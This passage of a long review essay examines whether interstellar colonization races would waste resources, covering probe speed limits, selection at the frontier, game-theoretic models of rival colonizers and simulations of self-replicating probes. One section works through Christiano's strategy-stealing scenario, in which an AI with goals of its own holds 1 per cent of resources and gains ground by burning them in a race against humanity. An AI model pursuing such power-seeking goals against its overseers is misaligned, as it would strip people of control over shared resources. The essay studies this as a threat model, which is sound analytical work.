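A grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, which Sandberg considers a plausible hazard, would destroy a 30-gram probe flying faster than about 13 per cent of light speed. A 5-kilogram probe could survive the same grain at 91 per cent of light speed, and a one-tonne probe could survive it at a γ of almost 300.

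Dust is more dangerous to light probes, so a rival can protect its probes by making them heavier, but they then take more energy to launch and stop. If the standard models of interstellar dust are right, large grains are so rare that the dust limit hardly matters, but Sandberg notes newer results suggesting they are more common. Shielding looks manageable at lower speeds. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft at 5 to 10 per cent of light speed from all but the largest grains, though nobody has tested this experimentally.

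Interstellar gas sets a firmer limit. To a fast probe, the hydrogen between the stars is a beam of high-energy protons. By Sandberg's formula, the beam delivers 46,000 watts per square metre at γ = 2 and 150,000 at γ = 3, about 34 and 110 times the strength of sunlight at the Earth. The temperature depends heavily on the probe's shape. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, while a one-metre rod with a tip of one square centimetre would not reach it until γ = 96. The protons also break bonds and set off showers of other particles inside the probe. Sandberg concludes that radiation becomes a problem for ordinary matter at a γ of a few.

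*Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (Gangwar, 2026) finds that gas barely slows a large probe even near light speed, but its claim that no passive material could survive the heating above a few tenths of light speed doesn't hold up. For a sphere 10 metres in radius at 99 per cent of light speed, the paper gives a heat load of 36.4 megawatts, although its own formula gives about 460. Even at 460 megawatts, a sphere that radiated heat evenly from its whole surface would settle at about 1,600 kelvin, below the melting point of iron.

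A speed ceiling somewhere between a γ of a few and a γ of 100 would stop rivals from using ever more energy to go faster, but not necessarily from putting resources into something else, such as more probes.

### How much of the prize the race consumes

Sandberg works through a race between two groups from the same solar system to a destination 200 light-years away. The first group holds 80 per cent of the system's resources, launches at once at 83 per cent of light speed, and arrives after 240 years. If the second group also launched at once, it would reach only 55 per cent of light speed and arrive after 361 years. Instead it spreads to nearby stars, collects their resources, and then launches a much faster fleet, which arrives first, after 214 years. The second group wins only if it gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years.

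With these numbers, the second group does best to gather matter for about 12 years, during which it takes control of about five solar systems' worth. At the density Sandberg assumes, there are about 130,000 solar systems' worth of matter within 200 light-years. The winner therefore burns about 0.004 per cent of the matter within the distance it crosses.

The example favors the second group by assuming that it can use new resources as soon as it reaches them. Sandberg cites an estimate of about 40 years to put a system to use, which would cancel the group's whole lead over this distance, though it would hardly matter over millions of light-years. Sandberg also says the first group makes a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed the same nearby stars with faster probes. If both groups gathered resources first, they would still burn only a small share of the Galaxy's matter. The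 matter needed to launch a given fleet grows in proportion to γ − 1, and the radius of the region that supplies it grows only as the cube root. Sandberg calculates that a γ of 100 million, at which the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang starts to destroy a probe, would require 100 million times as much matter as γ = 2 but a harvest radius only 464 times larger. If one solar system is enough at γ = 2, as Sandberg takes earlier work to show, the faster fleet would use about 0.04 per cent of the Galaxy's stars.

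The ordinary case is far cheaper. At γ = 3.7, one solar system's mass could send 5.4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes to each of 10 billion stars, which is more than the mass of Saturn's moon Mimas for every star. It could also send about 54,000 tonnes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, the region that a probe launched now could ever reach. (Sandberg gives a tenth of this, which appears to be a slip.)

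Sandberg therefore concludes that powering the expansion takes very little of what the expansion reaches. There are two exceptions.

Fast probes need redundancy, because some will be destroyed on the way. The chances of surviving each light-year multiply, so a small increase in danger can greatly raise the number of probes needed for a long trip. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 probes must set out at 99 per cent of light speed for one to reach the most distant galaxies. If dangerous dust were ten times as common, the number would be roughly 31 to the tenth power, or about 700 trillion. Even then, with the 5-kilogram antimatter probes they propose, reaching one such galaxy would take about a year of the Sun's output, after allowing for their estimates of inefficiency. Reaching a billion such galaxies would take a billion years of that output.

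Hanson's frontier, where an oasis loses all but one of its probes on average, falls under this exception.

The other exception arises when both sides fly as fast as matter can withstand. A group can then improve its chances only by launching more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, and these could in principle use up any amount of resources. How much each side would commit depends on what it expects the other to do, which is a question for game theory.

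Sandberg also warns against treating the result as a reason to let settlement proceed without constraint. Groups that lose contact before agreeing on ground rules could still waste a great deal by fighting or by rushing to use up resources. He cites an argument that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the very far future, when the universe will be colder and computation will take less energy. Using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. A race that burned little fuel could therefore still be a disaster if the colonists it left behind rushed to use up their resources.

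### Many short hops or a few long ones

Hanson's colonists fly a modest distance, stop, grow and launch again. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three stages would be enough to settle every reachable star. In their plan, a civilization takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun and launches probes straight at every reachable galaxy. Each probe that arrives builds its own collectors and sends probes to nearly every star in its galaxy at once. With fusion-powered probes, the first launch would take about six hours of the Sun's output if the replicators weigh 30 grams, or 11,400 years of it if they weigh 500 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that there is no need to hop from star to star, because a distant galaxy differs from a near one only in how long the probe coasts.

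They direct this argument at Hanson. They say that having at most a few steps between the first civilization and its last colony leaves far less opportunity for evolution to push colonists towards waste and makes the whole project easier to control from the centre.

The number of generations matters because selection compounds. In the worked example, a 1 per cent handicap nearly wipes out a lineage over 1,220 generations, but after two generations the lineage would still have 98 per cent as many colonies as its rival. Even a lineage that left half as many daughter colonies each generation would have a quarter as many colonies as its rival after two. New habits also take generations to spread, and if a colony's values change after the first of two hops, only one round remains.

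Long flights also make growth less important. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the work on Mercury would take 31 years. That is about a thousandth of 1 per cent of a 2.5-million-year flight to the Andromeda galaxy, so a colony that took twice as long to build its launchers would lose almost nothing.

The danger in flight determines whether long hops are possible. In the worked example of Hanson's model, one probe in 2.7 survives each 10 light-years. Crossing the Galaxy in a single hop would then take about 10 to the power 4,343 probes, an impossible number. For 3,500 probes to be enough, space would have to be about 1,200 times safer. Sandberg describes the risk as almost binary. Either the trip is safe enough that a few probes will do, or it is so dangerous that a civilization must send as many cheap probes as it can, and the cases in between need fine tuning. Armstrong and Sandberg's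 survival estimates apply to the nearly empty space between galaxies. They acknowledge that the space inside a galaxy is much dirtier, and that it may not be feasible to launch at the whole universe directly from the Sun. They propose adding a few staging points just outside the Milky Way.

Stopping can also extend a probe's range on very long trips, because a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands. Sandberg reports a calculation by Armstrong that a probe launched at half of light speed could reach 1.24 billion parsecs. If it stopped every billion years to refuel and speed up again, it could reach 2.31 billion parsecs, a volume of space more than six times as large. The gain is smaller for probes that start out closer to light speed. Stopping once every billion years would add perhaps a dozen generations. A lineage that stopped at every bright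 galaxy on its way would make only about 700 stops in 10 billion light-years, since these galaxies are about 14 million light-years apart on average.

Having few generations limits how much selection can change the colonists' values, but it doesn't protect anyone from a rival whose values are already bad. If one of the starting groups wants only to spread and has the resources to fly faster, it will win the contested galaxies in the first hop. Armstrong and Sandberg's reply works best where a single civilization controls the first launch.

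The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* raises a different objection, that probes sitting idle for millions of years would lose to probes that collected matter and copied themselves on the way. These could settle a whole galaxy as they arrived, without a second hop, and could do research to improve their engines. According to the post, they would burn a large part of the reachable universe as rocket fuel. The physics supports some of this. Matter between the stars is nearly at rest, so a craft must bring it up to its own speed before using it. Even with a perfect photon rocket, that takes about 14 kilograms of matter for every kilogram brought up to 99 per cent of light speed, and 45 for every kilogram at 99.9 per cent.

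But there is little matter to collect. At the density Sandberg uses for the gas inside our Galaxy, a one-square-metre scoop would gather about a hundredth of a gram per light-year. Commenters on the post also pointed out that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes a great deal of energy and gains little, so a straight path at the lower speed would beat a detour at the higher one. (It takes 3.5 times the energy and saves 0.9 per cent of the time.) The author replied that stops for matter could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90 per cent of light speed, and that probes would then compete mainly to make as few stops as possible. This competition would favour lineages with fewer generations, leaving selection fewer chances to act.

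### Carrying other goals

Part of the worry about frontier selection is that any goal other than spreading would slow a colonizer down. In 2012, Shulman estimated the effect of one such goal, an instruction to create good lives once the race is over. A probe needs an AI, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge, so the instruction might add one part in a billion to what it has to store. Storage is in turn a small part of a probe's mass. Shulman guessed that the instruction would slow the probe by about a trillionth, which would put it a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. Differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more.

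The guess depends on storage being a small part of the mass. In Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator, the data might take up a few grams, or about a tenth. Increasing the data's mass by one part in a billion would reduce the speed of a probe launched at γ = 2 by about 17 trillionths, because near light speed a given percentage increase in mass causes a smaller percentage decrease in speed. After 10 billion light-years the probe would arrive two months late, which is still negligible.

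Shulman's estimate of a trillionth covers only the resources needed to carry a goal. Acting on the goal during the race, for example by holding back 1 per cent of every colony's resources, would take far more. The estimate therefore applies only to colonists who race first and act on the goal later, and only if they keep to that plan.

Shulman also points out that the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach. Without that limit, any speed handicap would eventually be fatal, because even a lineage slower by a trillionth would be surrounded after a trillion trillion light-years. Within the reachable distance, a handicap that small cannot add up to much. By the geometry that Korolev and colleagues worked out for microbes, the faster lineage would push each shared border sideways by about 14,000 light-years after travelling 10 billion, or about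 a seventh of the width of our Galaxy.

The same limit gives colonists less reason to waste resources as the race goes on. Shulman imagines colonists behind the frontier taking apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, so they can advise those at the front on how to go a trillionth faster for a while. Such a project makes sense only while many unclaimed systems lie ahead, and few remain near the edge of the reachable universe.

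## Game theory: would rivals waste what they race for?

Hanson's frontier colonists don't have to understand the race they are in, because slow lineages fall behind the frontier and the ones that remain behave as if they had planned to win. But rivals who can build starships would presumably foresee the waste and could choose not to race. Their choice depends on what each expects the others to do and on how much more territory a bigger effort wins.

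### A contest for one galaxy

In an online exchange around April 2026, Wei Dai described a small game that makes the problem exact. Two players, A and B, each own half of Galaxy 1. Both want Galaxy 2, which nobody owns, and each can burn some of its own half to get there. If A burns an amount a and B burns b, A wins a/(a + b) of Galaxy 2. A's payoff is whatever it has left plus whatever it wins:

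U = (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Each extra unit that A burns uses up one unit of Galaxy 1 and wins new territory at a rate of b/(a + b)². A should stop when the gain equals the loss, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. B faces the same problem, so both burn the same amount c. The condition becomes 1/(4c) = 1, so c = 0.25.

Each player therefore burns half of what it owns. They split Galaxy 2 evenly, just as they would have if both had burned next to nothing, and finish with 0.75 each instead of almost 1. Neither can do better by changing only the amount it burns. If its rival burns 0.25, A finishes with 0.744 by burning 0.20 and 0.745 by burning 0.30.

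Each side would be tempted to break a promise to hold back. If both burned only 0.01 as agreed, each would finish with 0.99. But A could secretly burn 0.09, take 90 per cent of Galaxy 2 and finish with 1.31, leaving B with 0.59.

If the players then used Galaxy 2 as fuel in a contest for Galaxy 3, and so on, the same reasoning would apply at each step, and they would burn half of every galaxy except the last.

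### How much a bigger effort wins

Wei Dai's game assumes that players divide territory in proportion to their spending. To relax this, let A's share be aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ), where r measures how strongly shares respond to spending. The same steps as before give c = r/4. The table shows the results for two players, and for ten players who each start with a tenth of Galaxy 1.

| r | Share won by spending twice as much as a single rival | Share of Galaxy 1 that two players burn | Share that ten players burn |
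|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.3% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 25% | 45% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Spending also grows with the size of the prize. If r is 0.02 and the prize is 100 galaxies, two players would use up all of Galaxy 1, though that is only about 1 per cent of everything at stake.

The 2026 exchange was mostly a disagreement about r, although nobody used the symbol. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that a civilization could send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed with a tiny fraction of its resources, so using more would gain almost nothing, though he said he hadn't looked into it seriously. Another participant agreed that at speeds close enough to that of light, going faster gives no meaningful advantage. Wei Dai accepted this, but answered that a player could still win more by sending more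 colony ships, and warships to escort them.

The argument from speed depends on where the rivals start. Suppose two rivals launch at the same moment from opposite ends of a long line of galaxies, and each gets the galaxies it reaches first. Each rival's share is then its speed divided by the sum of the two speeds, so a probe that is 1 per cent faster wins only 50.2 per cent of the line. Near the speed of light, speed rises so slowly with energy that r is small. Counting only launch energy, r is 1/(γ(γ + 1)), which is 0.17 at γ = 2, 0.02 at γ = 6.6 and 0.009 at γ = 10. Greenblatt's guess looks right for rivals like these.

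If both rivals are in the same solar system and aim at the same targets, the slightly faster side wins all of them. So r has no upper limit, and each side has reason to spend all it can until both reach the speed ceiling. After that, if every probe is equally likely to land first, a side's chance of winning an oasis equals its share of the probes sent there, which is Wei Dai's original game with r = 1.

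The physics of speed doesn't settle how much the rivals burn. A better reason to expect little waste may be that nobody can burn a galaxy quickly. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so in a race lasting 100,000 years it gives off only a hundred-thousandth of its light. If players can use only a thousandth of Galaxy 1 before the race ends, they will waste at most a thousandth of it, even if r is 1. The participant who sided with Greenblatt argued similarly that most matter lies between the starting point and the far edge, and that by the time anyone has stopped to harvest it, the frontier has moved on.

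Wei Dai also had an answer to this. Probes may be unable to fly straight across the universe, and small black holes might let colonists quickly turn a star's mass into energy. Colonies in the middle would then have plenty of fuel and unclaimed targets within range. The answer needs both conditions, and the second relies on a technology much more speculative than a fast probe.

In the same exchange, the philosopher Toby Ord said he used to think Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of a galaxy's resources. After spending some time on the question, he had lowered that probability to about 30 per cent. He pointed out that Hanson never estimates in his papers what fraction of the total is lost, and that the results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Ord still thought it possible that rivals would waste a great deal by sending more and more craft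 to fight over each new system, but he said there were no strong arguments either way, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The exchange began with the more general question of whether people with good aims are at a disadvantage in a race like this. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) gives a reason to think they are not. Suppose an AI with goals of its own controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does, so humans as a whole should keep 99 per cent. Each group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence and decide later how to use that influence. Carl Shulman's Eudaimonians follow this strategy, racing as hard as the locusts and turning to welfare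 afterwards.

The argument builds on a result by Jessica Taylor about unit-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Wei Dai objected that a race for space is not such a game. In the contest above, the payoffs add up to 2 − a − b, so the total shrinks as the players burn more.

In Christiano's example, an AI owns 1 per cent of Galaxy 1, a united humanity owns the other 99 per cent, and r = 1. The AI burns everything it has, because it stands to gain much more than it loses. Humanity's best reply is to burn 0.09 of a galaxy, which wins it 90 per cent of Galaxy 2 and leaves it with 1.80 galaxies in total. The AI wins the other 10 per cent, so its share of the total rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Humanity could steal the AI's strategy by burning all of its 0.99, but it would then have only 99 per cent of Galaxy 2, a little over half of what it could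 have had.

This advantage also depends on r. If r were 0.02, the AI could win much more than 10 per cent of Galaxy 2, because spending would hardly affect shares, so a small fleet would do nearly as well as a large one. A low r therefore protects the commons from waste but does not secure a majority's share of it.

Christiano doesn't claim the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which matter here. Some players might threaten destruction to get a better bargain, some might take risks that more careful players won't, and others might have no scruples about how they acquire resources. Christiano also notes that colonizing faster would give access to more resources, but thinks the effect is small, since our decisions change the timing by decades and astronomical events take millions of millennia. This is reasonable for a civilization with space to itself,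 but it doesn't cover rivals who are after the same star systems, where a lead of one day can be enough to claim a system first.

Greenblatt defended a limited version of the idea. He thought that if people had fully solved the problem of giving AIs the goals they intend, the contest would be close to unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long run, because such people want long-lasting resources and the supply of those is roughly fixed. This is consistent with his view that the race burns very little, but not with the view that it burns half a galaxy.

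### Goals that slow a racer down

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same question in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in two versions in July 2025. He first set aside the worry that machines will outcompete human workers. He thinks they will, but they could still work on behalf of human values. He also set aside the difficulty of building AIs that pursue the intended goals, because it would put good values at a disadvantage only until somebody solved it.

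This leaves two problems that Carlsmith thinks people often confuse. The first is a race that makes all the participants worse off, such as an arms race or Hanson's burning of the commons. Since nobody wants the waste, the participants can in principle agree to avoid it, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilizations would often do so. He may have been more guarded in the shorter version of the talk. According to the notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, it was not at all clear how likely such coordination was to happen and succeed.

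A rival whose values are themselves an advantage is a harder problem. Carlsmith's main example is locust values. Suppose a colonist who reaches a new galaxy can burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. Anyone who wants to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would be horrified. Two such colonists could agree not to burn it, but a locust has no reason to agree because it has no other use for the galaxy.

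Carlsmith lists other handicaps. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which matters to them but not to their rivals. They may have fragile human bodies to protect, and may spend resources on preventing value drift or thinking about whether they are making a mistake. Of all these, he finds locust values the most worrying, though he says how bad they are depends on the physics of colonization, in which he isn't an expert.

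The benefit of travelling 1 per cent faster depends on where the rivals start. In the earlier example, the faster side gains an extra quarter of a percentage point of the line of galaxies. If both sides set out from the same place for the same targets, the faster side gets all of them.

One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence dominance holds in most respects, so that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Defence dominance would address Carlsmith's other fear about locusts, that they would force everyone else into an arms race. It is less reassuring about racers burning resources, because if the first to arrive can keep the oasis, racers have more reason to spend on getting there first. The same commenter noted that a rush to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to stop and reflect,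 whether or not locusts exist.

An audience member raised a different objection, that a given handicap might affect bad agents as readily as good ones. Carlsmith admitted that his method was a little unfair, since he could choose any possible value system as the opponent. Wanting to be a locust would be strange, and a real contest might never produce such an agent. But he also thinks there is a gradual pull toward such values, because agents who come to value growth and power for their own sake may do slightly better than agents who value them as a means. Frontier selection, if strong enough, would be one source of that pull.

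Carlsmith doubts that a locust world would be mindless. Real locusts are not very competitive, and taking a galaxy requires building excellent spaceships and continually solving new problems. Such a world would contain great intelligence and knowledge, and might contain consciousness if every sophisticated mind is conscious. He still thinks it could be very bad, and that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, though the power to impose those limits frightens him too.

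The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), he argues that kindness, friendship and a sense of justice evolved under intense competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Plankton also compete fiercely, yet the ocean contains a huge variety of them rather than one dominant type. If one type becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

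But Millidge says cooperation needs agents to meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and communicate easily, and the frontier lacks several of these conditions. Two colonies that race for an oasis 50 light-years away do so only once, and may never deal with each other again. Millidge says the best move in a single meeting like this is to betray. The conditions could hold much better inside a cluster of settled systems, or before anyone has left home.

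### Bargaining and the threat to burn

Rivals who can talk and trust each other to keep a deal have a strong reason to make one. A race between two ordinary players wastes 0.5 of a galaxy, and agreeing to split Galaxy 2 instead would avoid all of that waste. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a deal across light-years.

The gains from agreement could be even larger. Wei Dai mentioned that black holes might make resources worth more in bulk. A black hole can absorb waste heat from computation, and its capacity grows with the square of its mass, so two civilizations with half the matter each could together dispose of only half as much heat as one that had all of it. Both would then do better, on average, to draw lots for the whole than to divide it. Christiano also suggests lotteries, as a way for people with different aims to pool their influence.

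A deal to avoid the race may favor the player that doesn't mind waste. If r = 1 and B cares only about winning territory, not about what it burns, B burns its whole half of Galaxy 1. A's best reply is to burn 0.21, which wins it 29 per cent of Galaxy 2 and leaves it with a total of 0.59, including what remains of its half of Galaxy 1. If both sides instead keep their halves of Galaxy 1, A does better accepting just 9 per cent of Galaxy 2 than racing. B could take 71 per cent by racing, so it has little reason to settle for much less.

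A's one good offer is to take B's half of Galaxy 1, if B really has no use for it, and leave all of Galaxy 2 to B. A would then own a whole galaxy, as much as it could have hoped for from a fair deal with an agent like itself. But the offer fails if there are more galaxies to race for, because B will want its half of Galaxy 1 as fuel. It also fails if B is the purest kind of locust, which Carlsmith describes as wanting to burn resources for the sake of it, because such an agent doesn't value peace.

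An ordinary player can't get B's terms just by vowing to burn everything. Carrying out the vow against another ordinary player would leave it with 0.71, less than the 0.75 it would get from racing normally, and its rival can work this out. The threat is credible only from a player that loses little by carrying it out or has made itself unable to back down. This gives everyone a motive to pretend to be a locust, and a negotiator on another star might not be able to tell who was pretending.

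Threats can put much more at risk than a wasteful race. Christiano imagines a world in which 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another, and the 1 per cent threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The majority can't make the same threat, because they would be threatening to destroy what they already mostly own. Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is, but says it could be a big deal. One possible weapon is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly light speed and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter who expected defence dominance gave about a 40 per cent chance that anyone could trigger it.

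Wei Dai used a second game to show that the careful side can lose without anyone carrying out a threat. A, the careful side, values its own victory at 3, B's at 2 and the ruin of both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same choices, and if B passes too, a coin toss decides the winner.

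If A passed, B would press, because a 60 per cent chance of 3 is worth 1.8 and a coin toss only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 1.2 to A, a 60 per cent chance of 2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. No one presses the button and nothing is wasted, but B wins everything because ruin is no worse for B than losing.

Greenblatt thought negotiation over space would be fairly easy, because he didn't expect many negotiators to have strongly locust-like values. Wei Dai replied that negotiation is easy in the button game too.

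## Computer simulations of spreading civilizations and probes

Hanson's equations describe a frontier that the fastest lineages have already filled. A programmer could test whether they would fill it, and how long that would take, by giving each simulated colony its own habits, letting daughter colonies copy them with small errors, and following the colonies outward for hundreds of generations. Hardly anyone has done this. Most people who simulate colonization want to explain why no aliens have reached Earth, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, and they usually decide in advance how their colonists behave.

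### Colonies that lose interest

Hanson's 1998 paper reports that selection effects have appeared in simulations of colonization "across even relatively small scales", citing the sociologist William Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984). Bainbridge used a microcomputer to simulate cultural drift, which is random change in the parts of a culture that have little practical value to its members. The simulated civilizations grew into very irregular shapes, left habitable worlds near home empty, and expanded more slowly than in models without drift.

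These findings, from the paper's abstract, show drift rather than selection, since the habits that drift make little difference to success. The slower expansion is also a slight problem for Hanson's argument, since one lineage that kept up its pace should keep the frontier moving at full speed.

A simpler model shows how much the outcome depends on inheritance. In 1998 the NASA scientist Geoffrey Landis divided colonies into colonizers, which settle every free neighbouring site, and stay-at-homes, which settle none. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reran the model on a grid where each site has six neighbours and each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being a colonizer. Settlement stopped once stay-at-homes surrounded all the colonizers. In separate tests, Wiley then let colonies die after 20 time steps and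 gave each colony a 1 per cent chance per step of switching type. Either change opened gaps in the ring of stay-at-homes, and given enough time the colonists could reach every site.

These models assign each new colony's type at random, regardless of its parent's type. Every parent is a colonizer, since non-colonizing colonies have no daughters, yet two-thirds of the daughter colonies are non-colonizing. If half the daughters inherited their parent's type and the rest were assigned one at random with the same odds, two-thirds would be colonizers, and non-colonizing colonies would rarely form a closed shell around them.

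*Expanding advanced civilizations in the universe* (2005), by the physicist Claudius Gros, also assumes that colonies don't automatically take on all their parents' traits, but it uses equations rather than a simulation. Under this assumption, the number of expanding civilizations can level off instead of growing without limit. Gros concedes that his equations don't cover the few exceptional civilizations that might stay committed to expansion over cosmological times, which are the ones Hanson is worried about.

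### Parasites and their planets

Starling and Forgan (2018), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, treated civilizations as either parasites or partners of their home planets. They generated a mock Galaxy with billions of stars and planets, and repeated this 30 times. They gave each civilization a random, fixed number between −1 and +1. A civilization at −1 lives in balance with its planet, while one at +1 uses the planet up and is more likely to destroy itself before it can leave.

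When colonists stayed within their own planetary systems, extreme mutualists (those near −1) outnumbered extreme parasites by about five to one. Allowing interstellar flight at up to a hundred-thousandth of light speed roughly doubled the parasites' peak numbers. At a top speed of a ten-thousandth of light speed, a little under twice the speed of Voyager 1, parasites became the most numerous type. At a thousandth, they dominated, and the mutualists' peak fell by a factor of three.

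Most of this apparent frontier selection is built into the model's assumptions. Only parasites can send colonists to other stars, and the more parasitic they are, the faster they fly. Their colonies never send out colonies of their own, so there is only one generation and no traits are inherited. The settlers also take only planets where intelligent life would otherwise have evolved, so there is no empty frontier to race across. The model is more useful for weighing the advantage of speed against the risk that greedy civilizations may ruin themselves before launch, as Sagan and Newman supposed.

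Starling and Forgan conclude that mutualists probably prevail in the real Galaxy because the speeds at which parasites win are so hard to reach, but their figures don't support this. They calculate correctly that one tonne at a tenth of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, but call this about ten times the world's energy consumption. It is about eight hours' worth, since the world uses roughly 5 × 10²⁰ joules a year. They also suggest a practical limit near a ten-thousandth of light speed, but that assumes a rocket with the exhaust speed of a Saturn V. The Daedalus design would fly about 1,200 times as fast as that limit, and at such speeds their model would favour the parasites.

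*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* reaches a similar view of probes without simulating them. Biologists distinguish species that breed fast from species that raise a few offspring well. The second kind tend to win where living space is scarce. A star system holds far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so crowding would not slow the probes and they would breed fast.

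### Probes that eat other probes

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some probes might mutate into predators, since another probe is a convenient source of parts, and that this might keep probe numbers low. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the idea on a network of 500 stars. At each star the populations follow the standard equations for predators and prey. With R thousand prey and P thousand predators, and time in millions of years, Forgan's main case is

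change in R = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

change in P = RP − P

plus a small flow of both kinds between neighbouring stars. Without that flow, the equations balance at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star, where 20,000 prey could live if there were no predators. In the simulation the numbers rose and fell with a period of about 9 million years and then settled down. When Forgan cut the flow between stars to a millionth of its former value, settling down took 200 to 400 million years. The prey survived in every case, and Forgan concluded that predators can't explain why we see no probes.

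In Forgan's simulation of predator and prey probes, the probes never mutate. Both kinds start at the first star with fixed behavior and a fixed flight speed. In some runs the growth rate varies, but it is a property of the star, so a probe that leaves a fast-growing system doesn't carry that growth rate to the next one.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, added mutation. In their model, original probes turn into predators at a rate of 1 per cent per unit of time, and the predators can also live on ordinary raw material. The originals die out and the mutants replace them, multiplying about as fast as the originals would have.

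This model is probably the closest anyone has come to simulating a takeover by mutant probes, but the mutants win by eating the originals rather than by spreading faster. Without predation, they breed more slowly than the originals, at 0.75 per unit of time against 0.99. The model doesn't represent space, so it can't show what would happen at a frontier. Where probes are sparse and seldom meet, predation hardly matters and the outcome depends on breeding rates. With these numbers, the mutants at a thinly settled edge would level off at about 4 for every 100 originals.

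Wiley makes a related geometric argument that predators moving no faster than their prey can't catch prey moving outward. A predator that arises east of the home star may leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars behind it, but it can't stop the other probes from reaching the western edge of the Galaxy.

### How fast a front moves

*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the moving edge of settlement. Each simulation contains 10,000 habitable systems that drift past one another as real stars do. A settled system builds a probe, sends it to the unsettled system it can reach soonest, and starts building another.

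Let τ be the time needed to build a probe divided by the time a probe takes to fly its maximum range. If suitable stars are plentiful and evenly spaced at that range, then

front speed = probe speed × 1/(1 + τ)

This is Hanson's formula for one generation in different units, and it gives the same front speed for the worked example, where τ is 0.29. When stars are scattered at random, the average hop is shorter and the front moves a little more slowly. At τ = 1, it moves at 42 per cent of the probe's speed instead of 50 per cent.

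Launching new craft sooner speeds up the spread less when flights take longer. Of the two hypothetical colonies, whose craft flew at a tenth of light speed, the one that launched after 50 years spread a third faster than the one that launched after 100. At 1 per cent of light speed, the same difference in building time would change the front's speed by only about 5 per cent.

If habitable systems are scarce, hurrying gains nothing. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues estimate that, in the Sun's neighbourhood, once fewer than about 14 per cent of systems are habitable, a colony whose probes have a range of 10 light-years mostly has to wait for the stars' own motion to bring a target within reach. The front then moves with the fastest-drifting stars, at about 100 kilometres per second, and would still cross the Galaxy in about 300 million years. Selection for speed would stop there, but selection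 for range might be strong, because doubling the range puts eight times as many systems within reach.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also looked at what happens long after the front has passed, if settlements eventually die. Suppose a settlement lasts Tₛ years on average and needs Tₗ years to launch each probe, including any wait for a target. The share of habitable systems that are occupied then settles at

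X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ

A formula predicts the share of systems occupied from how long settlements last and how often they launch. If settlements last 400,000 years and launch every 100,000, three-quarters of the systems are occupied. Many systems stay empty when the two times are close, and civilization dies out when settlements die before they can launch. Another 117 simulations mostly agreed with the formula. In one, settlements lasted 125,000 years and the time between launches was 210,000, so the formula predicts an empty Galaxy. But clusters of neighbouring systems kept resettling one another, with large empty regions around them.

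Adding a second lineage to this equation shows that, if settlements are mortal, selection behind the frontier could reverse the effect of selection at the frontier. Suppose a hasty lineage launches every 10,000 years and its settlements last 50,000, while a patient one launches every 20,000 and its settlements last 200,000. The hasty lineage moves faster and takes the frontier. Behind it, 20 per cent of systems are empty at any time, so only one in five of a patient settlement's launches finds a free target. Each patient settlement therefore founds a colony every 100,000 years, or two in its lifetime, and the patient lineage grows. Once it has filled 90 per cent of the systems, a hasty settlement finds a free target only every 100,000 years but lasts 50,000 on average, so the hasty lineage disappears from the interior without being attacked.

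Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues could not have observed frontier selection in their simulations, because every simulated settlement has the same properties as the first. But they add the caveat that real settlements would vary, and that expansion would then probably be "dominated by the high-expansion-rate tail".

### Recent work

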